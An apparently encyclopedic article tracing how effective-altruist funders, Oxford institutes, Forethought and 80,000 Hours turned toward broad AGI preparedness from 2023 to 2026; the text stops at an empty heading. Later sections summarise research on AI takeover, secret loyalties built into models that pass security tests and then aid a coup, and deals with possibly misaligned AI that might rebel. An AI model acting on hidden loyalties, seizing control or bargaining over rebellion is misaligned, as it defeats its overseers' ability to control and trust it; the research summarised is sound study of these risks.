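# How AI-risk funders, research institutes and career advisers turned toward broad AGI preparedness, 2023–2026

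## The longtermist agenda and its institutions before the shift

AGI preparedness is work now on the full range of problems that artificial general intelligence (AGI) may bring. AGI means AI that can do almost any cognitive task about as well as a skilled person. The problems include alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the goals their developers or users intend. They also include the danger that a small group uses AI to gain extreme and lasting power, the possibility that AI systems have experiences that matter morally, economic disruption, and bad collective decisions when the stakes are high. Between 2023 and 2026, a number of funders, research institutes and career advisers turned toward this broad agenda. Most had grown out of the effective altruism movement and had spent years on alignment or on a longer list of risks to humanity's future.

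Between 2023 and 2026, some organisations widened their AI work beyond alignment, and some cut back on causes unrelated to AI. An organisation could make either change without the other. It could also take a new name or publish a new agenda without moving money or staff, so judging how much it changed requires knowing what it did beforehand.

### Effective altruism, longtermism and the ranking of causes

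Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good. The Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill started it around 2010. In *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, Alice Crary (2023), an opponent of the movement, traces it back to work on poverty in the global South and on the treatment of animals in factory farms. She reports that EA-affiliated groups came to direct more than $400 million a year.

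Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. If humanity survives, far more people may live in the future than are alive today, and if their lives count as much as ours, anything that changes their prospects matters enormously. The Global Priorities Institute (GPI), an Oxford research centre, chose a stronger version of this view as its first research focus. Its *Update on GPI's activities and plans for 2022* describes longtermism as roughly the idea that the most cost-effective ways to do good are those that influence the very far future, thousands or even millions of years from now.

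Effective altruists call a broad problem, such as global health or biosecurity, a cause area, and they treat work on different cause areas as competing uses of the same money and careers. 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice, ranks cause areas by importance, tractability and neglectedness, according to the EA Forum's *Global priorities research*. Importance is the good that would come from solving the whole problem. Tractability is the share of the problem that a given percentage increase in resources would solve. Neglectedness is the percentage increase in resources that one more dollar provides. The product of the three is the good done per extra dollar.

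As an invented example, suppose that solving problem A would save 10 million lives, that the world already spends $1 billion a year on it, and that each 1% of extra spending solves 0.1% of it. A donor who gives $1 million raises spending by 0.1%, which solves 0.01% of the problem and saves 1,000 lives. Solving problem B would save only 1 million lives, and each 1% of extra spending solves only 0.05% of it, but the world spends just $10 million a year on it. The same donation raises spending by 10%, which solves 0.5% of the problem and saves 5,000 lives. B is the better choice because so little is already spent on it. Once spending on B reaches $100 million, another $1 million saves only 500 lives, and giving to A saves more.

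### What longtermists worked on around 2020–2022

Two popular books set out the agenda. One was Ord's *The Precipice*, published in March 2020, which covers existential risks, or risks that threaten humanity's whole future. Global catastrophic risk is the wider category of worldwide harm to people, with existential risk as the extreme case. Ord gave rough odds of an existential catastrophe in the coming century: about one in ten from AI that escapes human control, one in thirty from engineered pandemics, one in a thousand each from nuclear war and climate change, and about one in six overall. These were personal judgements, accurate to an order of magnitude at best, but they ranked AI and engineered pandemics far above nuclear war and climate change.

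David Thorstad, a philosopher at GPI, later used simple arithmetic to question how much this justifies. If humanity faces a one-in-six risk of destruction in every century, forever, it can expect to survive about five more centuries. Eliminating this century's risk would raise that to six. An extra century would be very good, but far short of the astronomical value that longtermists often have in mind. To reach that value, one has to believe that the present danger is unusual and that risk will fall very low if humanity survives it. Many longtermists do believe this, in large part because they see AI as both the biggest threat and something that might end the period of threat.

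MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* followed in August 2022. Besides survival, MacAskill wrote at length about moral values. He argued that the abolition of slavery was not inevitable, and that whatever values prevail when a powerful enough technology arrives could last for a very long time. He saw AGI as the leading candidate for such a technology, since whoever controlled it might be able to make their own values permanent. The worry about who holds power after AGI therefore predates the turn to AGI preparedness.

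In practice, "AI safety" still mostly meant alignment, along with the newer field of AI governance. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) did a good deal to build both fields, and 404 Media's *Institute that pioneered AI existential risk research shuts down* reported that FHI named both among the ideas it had helped to start. Tom Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* describes how Jan Leike, after a period at FHI, helped to create reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Governance work started later, a delay that jackva, a forum commenter who wanted more social scientists in the movement, called a "blindspot". Research on the moral status of AI systems appeared in print later still. Every dated paper that the Global Priorities Institute lists under digital minds is from 2024 or 2025, but academic publishing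 is slow, so the work began somewhat earlier.

### Who paid, who researched and who recruited

The largest funder was Open Philanthropy, which mainly gave away the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna through their foundation, Good Ventures. When GPI opened in January 2018, Open Philanthropy provided £2 million and two private donors pledged another £2 million, according to the EA Forum's *Global Priorities Institute*. By January 2022 GPI had 15 full-time researchers in philosophy and economics. Ord worked at FHI, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded in 2005 with a small part of a gift of over £70 million from the IT entrepreneur James Martin. Bostrom hired people to think about questions that other academics avoided.

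The Centre for Effective Altruism, which Ord and MacAskill founded in 2012, supported the effective altruism community. It and 80,000 Hours shared a parent charity, Effective Ventures. Smaller donors could give through public funds, including the Long-Term Future Fund.

The parent charity's reported income rose sharply just before the shocks of late 2022. *barkbellowroar's quick takes*, a forum post about its accounts, reports income of just over £138 million for the year to June 2022, about £95 million more than the year before. Open Philanthropy was the main source. Another forum user warned that part of the increase might come from a change in how the accounts treated the American sister charity, so actual growth may have been smaller.

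### Zabel's case for talking about the risk directly

Claire Zabel, who led the Open Philanthropy team that funded longtermist community-building, wrote a memo for a retreat in July 2022. She published it with light edits in June 2023 as *EA and Longtermism: not a crux for saving the world*, giving her personal view and not the funder's position. A crux is a belief that would change your conclusion if you gave it up.

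Zabel began by describing how people like her had come to work on AI or biosecurity. They first took up EA's general principles, then met the philosophical arguments about the far future. That route made sense when the dangers seemed remote, because only someone who cared about the distant future would bother with them. But by 2022 many of these people thought that transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society on the scale of the industrial revolution, might be close. If they were right, telling someone that "you and your loved ones might literally die" would be enough to make the case without the philosophy.

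Asking recruits to accept EA and longtermism first would then have drawbacks and little benefit. Zabel thought it put off capable people who found the ideas too utilitarian or too abstract. She also questioned the honesty of introducing newcomers to a broad project of doing good while expecting them to end up working on one specific problem. She doubted that existential-risk workers who woke up with no memory of how they got there would design a recruitment path that runs through moral philosophy. *Talking about longtermism isn't very important* makes a similar argument, that longtermism is not needed to make existential risk a top priority.

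Zabel's argument was weakest in its evidence about recruits. She conceded that a surprisingly large share of the people doing useful work on existential risk had come in through EA, and that she knew of relatively few who had come through the risk message alone. She added in 2023 that this had been truer a year earlier. Jelle Donders raised a different objection, that an effective altruist will take existential risk seriously for as long as it really is a top priority, but someone recruited to existential risk has no such reason to move on when priorities change. The commenter OllieBase imagined the movement making the same simplification in the early 2010s, with the pitch that good charities are very effective and you should give to them. A movement built on that pitch might have taken much longer to notice AI.

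This seems a strong objection to replacing EA outreach, but Zabel proposed only a "medium-sized reallocation" for a few years, with the EA route kept strong. She also wanted to change the message more than the work behind it, and did not ask anyone to look beyond alignment and biosecurity. In a 2022 aside about what was "imaginable", she did mention that the welfare of digital minds might one day seem more important from an EA perspective than preventing misaligned AI, and that the two aims might conflict.

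### FTX and ChatGPT

Between the memo and its publication, the movement lost a major donor and AI gained wide public attention. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was a prominent supporter of EA and a friend of MacAskill, as Oxford's student newspaper, Cherwell, noted. A jury later convicted him of fraud. FTX's charitable arm had been a new and very large source of longtermist grants for most of 2022. That money disappeared within days, and EA's reputation suffered.

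Wytham Abbey, a manor house near Oxford that Effective Ventures bought as a workshop venue, illustrates the effect on funding. Max Daniel of Open Philanthropy compared the abbey's running costs with the value of its events and found that it would have comfortably met the funding bar in force before November 2022 but clearly failed the stricter one that followed. His comparison doesn't establish why the bar rose, but the timing suggests a link to the collapse of FTX that month.

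OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of that November and its stronger model GPT-4 in March 2023. Zabel's 2022 draft had listed AI progress as one of several reasons why a direct message about risk might now work, along with COVID-19 and a series of political upheavals. In 2023 she added a note that AI progress now seemed a stronger consideration than all the others.

So by 2023 there were two reasons to drop the old vocabulary, because the brand was damaged and a much easier argument was available. It is hard to say how much each contributed. In November 2023, Barnes (2023, *Tom Barnes's Quick takes*) described a general move among EA organisations over the previous six months from "longtermism" to "global catastrophic risks". His examples included Zabel's own team, which Open Philanthropy had renamed GCR Capacity Building. Barnes was mildly against the trend. He thought it might bring in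 more resources, but would crowd out longtermist projects that do not concern catastrophes and might make the community reason less well.

The new label apparently redirected little money away from GPI, whose philosophers continued to receive funding under it. Good Ventures lists a four-year grant of £2,391,333 to the institute, which followed one made in April 2020 and which Open Philanthropy filed under research on "humanity's long-run future". Some time after February 2023, Open Philanthropy recommended another £2,395,000 for the institute under "global catastrophic risks". The earlier grant was for general support and the later one for operating costs, so the near-identical sums may be a coincidence.

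### Why the Oxford institutes closed

FHI shut on 16 April 2024, and the record points to a dispute with the university as the cause, rather than the move from the old agenda to the new one. Ough traces the decline to late 2020, when Oxford froze FHI's hiring (barkbellowroar dates the freeze to 2021). Oxford also froze its fundraising. FHI could not always take the money donors offered. When a philanthropic funder offered to expand Jan Kulveit's COVID-19 forecasting project, the university found the grant too difficult to accept. Staff joked about a unit of effort called "the Oxford", equal to reading and writing 308 emails, the number it had taken to get one small grant paid into their account. In late 2023 the Faculty of Philosophy decided not to renew the remaining contracts.

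Accounts differ on who was to blame. Former staff told Ough that the faculty set out to stifle them. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had also worked there, wrote that FHI "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". Owen Cotton-Barratt, on resigning in August 2021, criticised Bostrom for putting his own research ahead of relations with the university. In a statement quoted in the Oxford Times' *Oxford University close Elon Musk funded humanity institute*, the university said only that it regularly considers the best structures for research.

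Some people suspected that the cause was the scandal of early 2023 over a racist email that Bostrom had sent in the 1990s. A commenter in the thread *FHI has shut down yesterday*, who had been consulted for a review of FHI's position before the scandal, replied that relations were already highly dysfunctional. Bostrom wrote that FHI had "basically served out its purpose" now that such work had much broader support. This was the closest thing to a change of view in the affair, and it came after the institute had been unable to hire for three years. GPI, which sat in the same faculty and studied many of the same questions, reported continuous growth in January 2022, while FHI was frozen. This suggests that the faculty's trouble was with FHI rather than with longtermist research in general.

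GPI closed at the end of July 2025, and the announcement on its website gave no reason. The best first-hand evidence about why comes from a discussion eight months earlier, when GPI published new research agendas that gave more room to AI, digital minds and psychology (Global Priorities Institute, 2024). A reader posting as lilly asked how an institute with a shrinking budget could broaden its scope, pointing to an apparent year without Open Philanthropy grants. Eva Vivalt, the director, answered that funding was "not as free as it was previously" and that this meant different decisions at the margin. But she called the picture misleading. GPI had other funders, its grants covered activities years ahead, and it had skipped a year of its fellowship programme mainly because the programme took up researchers' time. Vivalt was also leaving, for personal reasons. She had explained in *Current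 plans as the incoming director of the Global Priorities Institute* (2023) that she was coming on leave from a post in Toronto.

Tighter funding and a director's departure are plausible causes of GPI's closure, but neither has been established. Vivalt gave no sign in her answer that GPI or its funders had given up on the research. She thought the field had matured enough for most of the research to happen at other universities. That might make an institute easier to close, but she offered it as a strategy for GPI, not as a reason to close it.

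The Atlas Fellowship, a programme for talented teenagers, is a clearer example of mixed motives. When the organisers announced its end in 2023, they said that the funding landscape had changed, that the programme had achieved less than they expected, and that some staff thought they would do more good in AI safety careers. Staff did therefore leave at least partly for AI, though for AI safety as it then stood rather than for a wider agenda.

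When GPI closed, an admirer asked on the forum whether donating to Forethought, a research nonprofit MacAskill had also helped set up, would support the same kind of work. Another user, barkbellowroar, answered that it would not, because Forethought had shifted its focus to AGI.

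## Forethought and the argument that alignment is not enough

Forethought, a small research nonprofit in Oxford, had changed its subject. It now studies how the world might get through the arrival of superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Max Dalton, William MacAskill, Tom Davidson and Amrit Sidhu-Brar started it in mid-2024 and launched it publicly in March 2025, with money from two wealthy donors they did not name. They built it out of the Forethought Foundation for Global Priorities Research, in which MacAskill had been involved. The new team kept the foundation's legal and administrative base and part of its name, but ended its fellowships and considered itself a new project.

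The old foundation dealt with global priorities research, the general study of which problems most deserve resources. The new organisation works only on AI, but it set out to look beyond alignment. Forethought says on its *Donate* page that most earlier work went into misalignment partly because a few people had made the case for it early, and that other problems are now especially neglected. On the same page, it presents itself as an heir to three groups that no longer exist: the Future of Humanity Institute, the Global Priorities Institute, and Open Philanthropy's Worldview Investigations team, where Davidson had worked.

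### Why MacAskill changed direction

MacAskill had been an associate professor of moral philosophy at Oxford, according to Forethought's *William MacAskill* page. In a podcast interview with 80,000 Hours, he gave three reasons for moving to what he called "AGI preparedness". The main one was that he now expected AGI much sooner. He took seriously the possibility that human-level AI would arrive within three to five years and that an intelligence explosion would soon follow. In such an explosion, AI would speed up research, including AI research, so much that decades of progress would happen in years.

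He had also attended the seminars for Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* in 2012 and 2013, which frustrated him at the time because the ideas seemed too remote to influence anything. Those ideas went on to shape much of the later debate about misaligned AI, and he thought early work on other neglected problems might do the same. Finally, the work suited him, because the questions were large and messy and a background in ethics helped.

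MacAskill had once argued against the idea that people alive today happen to live at an unusually important time, because such a coincidence seemed unlikely and technological progress had been steady for a century. He told 80,000 Hours that he had since been comparing two ways of forecasting. One is to assume that broad trends will continue. The other is to reason from the underlying mechanism, as people did in early 2020 when they saw what exponential growth in COVID cases would soon lead to. He thought the second had done better on COVID, solar power and AI. But he kept no formal score, and he volunteered that superforecasters, people with exceptionally good forecasting records, do not share many of his views. The comparison explains why he changed his mind, but it is fairly weak evidence that an intelligence explosion is coming.

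### A century of progress in ten years

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025), published at the launch, was the fullest statement of the new agenda. MacAskill and Moorhouse argued against the view, which they thought common among people who expect superintelligence, that everything depends on alignment because humanity will either fail at it and permanently lose control, or succeed and let AI solve all the other problems.

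MacAskill and Moorhouse began by asking readers to imagine the changes of 1925 to 2025 squeezed into the ten years after 1925. The Manhattan Project would start in October 1926, and the bomb would fall on Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban Missile Crisis would last 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real crisis, wrote that having to decide within 24 hours would probably have led to a much riskier course. The problem is that technology would speed up while people and institutions would not. If everything ran ten times faster, history would come out the same. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the problem to living through the same century while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

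Their case for expecting such a decade starts from growth rates. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. The research effort of AI systems was growing about 25-fold a year in early 2025, an increase of 2,400%, or 600 times the human rate. The computing power used to train the largest models was growing about 4.5-fold a year, and better algorithms roughly tripled what each unit of computing power could achieve. MacAskill and Moorhouse round the product down to ten and assume that a model of a given ability therefore needs a tenth as much computing power to run each year. Prices roughly support this, since the cost of matching GPT-3.5, a model from late 2022, fell 500-fold in under three years. The computing power available to run models was also growing 2.5-fold a year, and multiplying this by ten gives the 25-fold growth.

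The difference in growth rates matters little while AI's contribution to research is very small, but becomes important once AI contributes as much as all human researchers together. The authors call this point parity and think AI will probably reach it within two decades. They give a conservative and an aggressive scenario for the ten years after parity. In the conservative scenario, power shortages have stopped training runs from growing, and other improvements have slowed by about 30%. In this scenario there is also no software feedback loop, in which AI systems write better AI algorithms, and the resulting systems write still better ones, without any new chips.

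| | Early 2025, per year | Conservative scenario | Aggressive scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power for training | 4.5× | no growth | 2× a year (1,000× in ten years) |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 3× | 2.5× a year (10,000×) | 5× a year (10 million×) |
| Computing power for running models | 2.5× | 2× a year (1,000×) | 2.5× a year (10,000×) |
| AI research effort | at least 25× | 5× a year (10 million×) | 25× a year (100 trillion×) |
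| Human researchers | 1.04× | 1.04× | 1.04× |

Ten million times more research effort does not bring ten million times more progress. To allow for diminishing returns, MacAskill and Moorhouse use a standard equation from growth economics:

growth rate of technology = α × S^λ × A^(−β)

Here S is research effort, A is the level of technology and α is a constant. They set λ at 0.75 because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work, so ten times the effort gives only about 5.6 times the progress. They set β at 2.4 because the easy discoveries come first. Each time technology doubles, the same effort produces less than a fifth of the growth it did before. Both values follow work by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues.

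The footnotes to the June 2025 version of *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* show the rest of the calculation. If research effort grows at 4% a year, technology eventually grows at 0.75 × 4% ÷ 2.4, or 1.25% a year, which makes it about 3.5 times as productive after a century. To fit that century of progress into ten years, technology must grow ten times as fast. Research effort must first jump by a factor of about 21.5, because 21.5 to the power of 0.75 is ten. It must then grow by 40% a year for ten years to offset ideas getting harder to find, which multiplies it by another 29. In total, research effort must increase by a factor of about 620.

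In the conservative scenario, the figure is ten million. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that technology would reach around 50 times its starting level by the end of the decade, equal to more than 300 years of progress at the old rate. Solving their equation in continuous time gives closer to 280 years. Either way, the model predicts far more than a century of progress in a decade, even without AI improving its own algorithms.

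Research also needs laboratories, equipment and time for experiments to run. The authors therefore also consider a case in which thinking accounts for 70% of research input and the other 30%, which is physical, does not grow. AI effort would then have to grow roughly 7,000-fold. They allow for 10,000-fold, which is still 1,000 times less than the growth in their conservative scenario. They add that progress can be uneven and still amount to a century's worth overall, with mathematics and computer science advancing quickly while drug trials take as long as they do now. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that people might still not know what makes a good diet, because the ideal trial would take 70 years.

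The most damaging point is in a footnote that credits Phil Trammell. If researchers can divide some tasks among any number of people but have to do others in sequence, a growing workforce runs out of tasks to divide, and progress might then rise only with the logarithm of effort. Leaving aside the growing difficulty of finding ideas, ten million times more effort multiplies the rate of progress by about 178,000 under the original equation, but by only about 13 under the logarithmic one. That barely exceeds the threshold of ten, and MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that once the difficulty of finding ideas is included, "the case no longer seems clear".

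The argument therefore holds up well against the usual objection, that AI progress may slow down, but much less well if most research has to happen in sequence. Nobody has observed a research workforce millions of times larger than today's, so choosing between the two curves is largely guesswork. Some critics doubt that AI will reach parity at all. MacAskill and Moorhouse still think a century's progress in a decade is more likely than not after parity. They say their practical advice needs only a serious chance of it, because most of the preparations would waste little if the explosion never comes.

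### The grand challenges

MacAskill and Moorhouse use the name "grand challenges" for developments that could make the future significantly better or worse depending on how society handles them. Their list covers:

- AI takeover, in which misaligned AI systems gain lasting control over humanity.
- New means of destruction, such as engineered pathogens, much larger nuclear arsenals and insect-sized drones. A single large hangar could hold one deadly drone for every person on Earth.
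- Concentration of power. A dictator with automated soldiers and officials no longer needs human supporters, who might desert.
- Lock-in of values, for example through AI that never wavers in its loyalty to a regime, or treaties that neither side can ever leave.
- AI agents and digital minds, including what rights AI systems should have if their experiences matter morally. A rule of one vote per copy would favour whichever system copied itself fastest.
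- The ownership of resources in space.
- Competitive pressure that rewards whoever takes the most risks or hands over the most decisions to AI.
- Damage to collective reasoning, from mass persuasion or from people becoming so wary of persuasion that they ignore good advice.
- Great wealth that never reaches most people.
- Problems that nobody has thought of yet.

MacAskill called this list a litany. He also told 80,000 Hours that a "significant" effect might mean 0.1% of the expected value of the future. Because that threshold is so low, being on the list shows very little about how much money or how many careers a problem deserves. Each problem needs its own argument, and space is a good test case because it sounds the most far-fetched.

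If robots can build factories and factories can build robots, industry could keep doubling until it runs short of energy or materials. Both are much more plentiful away from Earth, which receives only about one two-billionth of the Sun's output. The first country or company to exploit these resources could come to dominate all the others without attacking anyone, or even making anyone poorer. MacAskill and Moorhouse point to Russia, which expanded its territory 50-fold between the mid-1500s and 1900, partly through better weapons, and still draws much of its power from that land.

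The stakes are larger still beyond the Solar System. The authors count about 10 billion reachable galaxies. Sending a one-kilogram probe towards each of them at 99% of the speed of light would take less energy than the Sun gives off in a minute. If star systems are easier to defend than to attack, whoever settles them first could keep them indefinitely.

This work is worth starting in the 2020s because people are writing the rules now. The last major space treaty has lasted almost 60 years with little change, and MacAskill and Moorhouse expected important new agreements by around 2027, which might still be in force when a race begins. States could agree to ban claims on space resources or require United Nations approval for them, with the limits taking effect only once the space economy reaches, say, 1% of the size of Earth's. They could also require broad international consent for missions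 to other stars. In *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?*, MacAskill adds that governments could agree to interpret the existing treaty as clearly prohibiting resource grabs.

A treaty will not stop a country that is already strong enough to ignore it. MacAskill and Moorhouse answer that a clear breach would make other countries more likely to step in while they still can. That is plausible, but they might have little time to do so. A Forethought podcast discusses how SpaceX could give the United States around 99% of global launch capacity once its Starship rocket is flying.

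The institute's later research suggests that the worst case is fairly unlikely. In a paper listed in Forethought's *Our research*, Jordan Stone, Avi Parrack and Moorhouse put the chance that growth in space gives the first mover a big but recoverable lead at about 85%, and the chance that it gives a decisive advantage at about 5%. A 5% chance of permanent domination seems to justify funding a few specialists in space law, but not spending a large part of a movement's money on the problem.

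### Could aligned AI deal with the rest?

Someone who accepts the whole list might still think the sensible plan is to work on alignment now and leave everything else to AI. On this view, a misaligned superintelligence would take over, so the ownership of asteroids wouldn't matter, while an aligned one would be better than any human at drafting space treaties.

MacAskill and Moorhouse accept part of this. They see little point in searching for new drugs by hand if AI will soon do it much faster. They would also postpone most work on nanotechnology and on technology that reshapes people's preferences.

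MacAskill and Moorhouse's best reply is that AI might be good enough to help a president or a chief executive take over a country well before it is good enough to solve the world's problems. They expect this danger to arrive before the danger of AI taking over on its own, because a takeover is easier for AI with the help of willing humans who already have some power. The people who seized power would also control the better AI that came later, and they would not ask it to give their power back. Alignment in the usual sense does not help here, because an AI that does what its users intend would also help a user who wants to become a dictator.

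A defender of the objection could say that "aligned" should mean aligned with humanity as a whole. The objection then holds, but only because alignment now includes the question of whom AI should serve, one of the problems the plan was supposed to leave for later.

Some of the other replies depend on opportunities that close early. Politicians serve for years, treaties take years to negotiate, and even superintelligent advice might not make people agree much faster. This argument is convincing as long as humans still make the decisions, but it matters less if they hand most of them to AI.

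Another argument is that some bargains are possible only while nobody knows who will win, because the winner has no reason to make a deal once the race is over. For example, the United States and China could each agree to share power and wealth if they reach superintelligence first. A guaranteed 20% of everything is worth more to a country than a 20% chance of all of it, because even a fifth of so much wealth would buy most of what it wants.

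The reasoning is sound, but its conditions are hard to meet. The loser has to trust the winner to keep its word, and MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that making such promises credible is very hard. Both sides also have to be unsure who will win, because a government that expects to win has less reason to sign. In another paper in the Forethought catalogue, Parrack puts America's AI computing power at about nine times China's.

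MacAskill and Moorhouse also argue that early work can improve the help that AI eventually gives. This work can affect whether officials are allowed to use the best systems, whether those systems flatter them, and who else has access. This seems right, and people who want to leave everything to aligned AI should agree, since their plan fails if governments can't use the AI or won't listen to it.

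The other half of the objection is that nothing else matters if alignment fails. This is true in the worlds where it fails, but the other challenges still matter in the rest. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that he put the existential risk from AI at 1% to 10%, and that some people who put the risk of an AI takeover catastrophe at 70% also supported the agenda. The other challenges keep 90% of their importance if the risk is 10% and 30% if it is 70%, which is a third as much but still substantial. However, preventing takeover is seven times as important at the higher risk, so its importance relative to the other challenges grows by a factor of 21.

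People with different estimates of the chance of takeover should therefore divide their money and time very differently, and MacAskill agreed that how to divide them was the big question. Someone who thinks takeover is almost certain can reasonably ignore most of the wider agenda. At lower estimates, the small number of people working on the other problems is a reason to work on them, just as low existing spending raises a cause's priority in the usual ranking of causes.

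Working on alignment alone can also make other problems worse. A single international AGI project might reduce the pressure to cut corners on safety, but it would put more power in one place. Giving AI systems rights might reduce their reasons to rebel, but it could rule out some methods of aligning them. MacAskill and Moorhouse are persuasive on this point, which doesn't depend on any estimate of takeover risk.

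### What to do now

Because nobody knows which challenges will matter most, MacAskill and Moorhouse prefer preparations that help with several at once. Some are routine administrative changes. In early 2025, British and American civil servants who worked on sensitive matters could not easily use the best publicly available models, and governments could change their rules and start training staff. Other preparations would take more organising. Decision-makers could agree in advance on a sign that an intelligence explosion has begun, such as AI doing half the labour of machine learning research, so that they notice it even if it happens in small steps. Machine learning researchers could form a union and refuse to work for companies that cross certain lines, but they would need to do this soon, because they lose their bargaining power once AI can do their jobs.

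The authors also want more work on model specs, the documents in which AI companies set out how their models should behave. One question is how confident an AI system should be before it refuses a president's order that may be unconstitutional. On digital minds, they suggest minimum design standards, which might require that a sentient system be able to say what it wants, refuse a task for good reasons and express a wish to leave its situation. They are much less sure which legal rights to recommend and mostly ask for research.

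MacAskill and Moorhouse also suggest that the world could start the explosion earlier, for instance by improving algorithms sooner, so that less room for sudden improvement remains later. This proposal is harder to accept because, although it might slow the fastest period, it would also leave less time for every other preparation on their list.

### From coups to viatopia

*AI-Enabled Coups*, Forethought's next major paper, published in April 2025, addressed the threat that aligning AI does least to remove: a small group could use AI to seize power, even in an established democracy. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe three ways this could happen. Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are loyal only to them. People who run AI projects could build secret loyalties into their systems, so that, for example, a military robot passes its security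 tests and later takes part in a coup. Or a few insiders could keep the best systems to themselves and use them for strategy, persuasion, cyberattacks and weapons design. The authors recommend that companies audit their systems for hidden loyalties and share access to the best ones, and that governments buy critical systems from several suppliers.

The work has moved some way beyond papers. Forethought's *2025 Fundraiser* outlines plans to support technical research on detecting secret loyalties and to work with AI companies on safeguards. On Forethought's page on the funding site Manifund, *Research on how to navigate the transition to a world with superintelligent AI systems*, a commenter called Serhat asked what evidence shows how likely these threats are relative to one another, and how anyone could test the safeguards. Likelihood is hard to estimate because nobody has yet staged such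 a coup. Testing should be easier, at least for audits, because one team can train a secret loyalty into a model and see whether another team finds it.

In August 2025 MacAskill published the series *Better Futures*, which widened the aim as well as the list of threats. Longtermists had mostly tried to prevent catastrophe, and MacAskill argued that they should also try to improve the futures in which humanity survives. Suppose, with invented numbers, that humanity has an 80% chance of surviving and will achieve only 10% of what it could if it does. Making survival certain would raise the expected value of the future by a quarter, while raising the 10% to 20% would double it.

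In *Beyond existential risk*, MacAskill and Assadi (2026) applied this argument to Bostrom's principle that reducing existential risk should come before almost everything else. They say the principle assumes most possible futures are either nearly worthless or nearly the best possible, in which case avoiding disaster would be almost all that mattered. They think people can also greatly affect the long-term future by influencing which values, institutions and distributions of power become permanent.

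*What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?* summarises the practical side of *Better Futures*. One reader replied that people agree much more about what they want to avoid than about what they want. This is a serious difficulty because, although almost everyone opposes extinction, anyone planning for a truly great future has to say what would make it great.

MacAskill's answer is "viatopia" (Forethought, *Viatopia*, 2026), a state of society that is likely to lead to a very good future, whatever that turns out to be. *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think* (Wiblin, 2026) reports that MacAskill compares viatopia to the convention that wrote the US Constitution, which fixed a way of making decisions and left the outcomes open. Aiming for viatopia avoids choosing a utopia, but people still have to agree on who takes part and how widely to share power.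 MacAskill wants to share it widely, but acknowledges that many people who worry about existential risk would prefer very few actors in control during the most dangerous period.

The same interview covers two other parts of the 2026 agenda. The first, AI character, is about the personality and dispositions that companies give their models. MacAskill argued that if AI ends up doing most of the world's work, a few people inside AI companies are now choosing the character of most of the future workforce, including advisers to heads of state. He prefers a middle ground between an AI that does whatever its owner wants and one that entirely follows its own goals. Such a system would have some concern for other people and would encourage users to reflect, without promoting a particular moral view.

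Wiblin pointed out that many people would find this creepy, especially if the values came from people they disagreed with. MacAskill replied that the values should be broad and uncontroversial. That seems workable for advice on cheating on a partner, one of his examples, but it gives less guidance in a constitutional crisis, when both sides think their own position is uncontroversial.

The second part is about making deals with AI systems that may be misaligned. Suppose an AI system has a 50% chance of seizing a world economy worth a quadrillion dollars. If it values every dollar equally, no payment under $500 trillion will persuade it to cooperate. In a paper that Forethought posted on the EA Forum in June 2026, Elliott Thornley and MacAskill therefore propose that developers train AI systems to be risk-averse, so that each extra dollar matters less to them than the last. As an invented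 example, suppose the same system valued each doubling of its wealth equally and would have $1,000 left after a failed rebellion. It would then accept any guaranteed payment above $1 billion.

The price falls by a factor of 500,000, but the system still has to believe that humans will pay. No court would enforce its contract, and it can't easily tell a real offer from a test. MacAskill suggested that dedicated nonprofits hold the money, and that companies promise never to use a special phrase deceptively. Forethought had set out to look beyond alignment, but this work also gave it a new approach to try against AI takeover.

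### Money and influence

Forethought's staff and budget grew along with its agenda. It launched with enough money to last until about March 2026. Forethought told potential donors on Manifund that by late 2025 it had raised $5.2 million in 12 months from private donors and institutions. According to its fundraising page, it planned to spend $4.1 million in 2026 on about 13 full-time staff, or $5.1 million on 16 if it could raise more. Its *About us* page now lists 14 people. Even the $4.1 million budget was more than either of the Global Priorities Institute's two largest known grants.

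Little of Forethought's money seems to have come from Open Philanthropy. The funder, by then renamed Coefficient Giving, assessed Forethought and recommended it to other donors, but its main backer, Good Ventures, did not consider Forethought a good fit for its preferences. Neel Nanda, a Google DeepMind researcher who directs some grants on Manifund, gave this as one reason for funding Forethought. He said he had not engaged much with the research and was relying partly on the opinions of people he respected.

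Most of the evidence of Forethought's influence comes from Forethought itself. It reports that it advises staff at leading AI companies, and that its work led the investor Geoff Ralston to create a venture fund for AI safety. This suggests that people with money and influence are paying attention, but as Serhat objected, attention doesn't show that any risk has fallen. A clearer case is 80,000 Hours, which told Forethought that its research was one of the main influences on a new ranking of the world's most pressing problems.

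## 80,000 Hours and career advice for the AGI transition

80,000 Hours published that ranking in June 2025, about three months after it announced that it would focus on helping people make the arrival of AGI go well. The charity, named for the approximate number of hours in a working life, runs a website, a podcast, a video channel and a job board, offers free calls with advisers and suggests candidates to employers. Its choice of subjects matters to the effective altruism movement because so many people join through it. 80,000 Hours (2025) reported that 59% of effective altruists in a 2024 survey named it as important for getting involved, more than named anything else.

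*A 15-year search for the world's most pressing problem*, by Benjamin Todd, describes how 80,000 Hours, which he founded with MacAskill, came to focus on AI. It started with global health. The poorest people in the world are about 20 times poorer than the poor in rich countries, so Todd estimates that money helps them about 20 times as much. Choosing the best health programmes multiplies the effect by about five, making it 100 times as large. The same search for large, neglected problems led to factory farming, then to future generations and, in 2014, to catastrophic pandemics. In 2016 a neural network mastered the board game Go much sooner than expected, and 80,000 Hours decided that AI was the most important problem.

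AI has been at the top of 80,000 Hours' list ever since. In 2025, the organisation began giving more of its work to AI and covering more AI problems.

### The 2025 strategy

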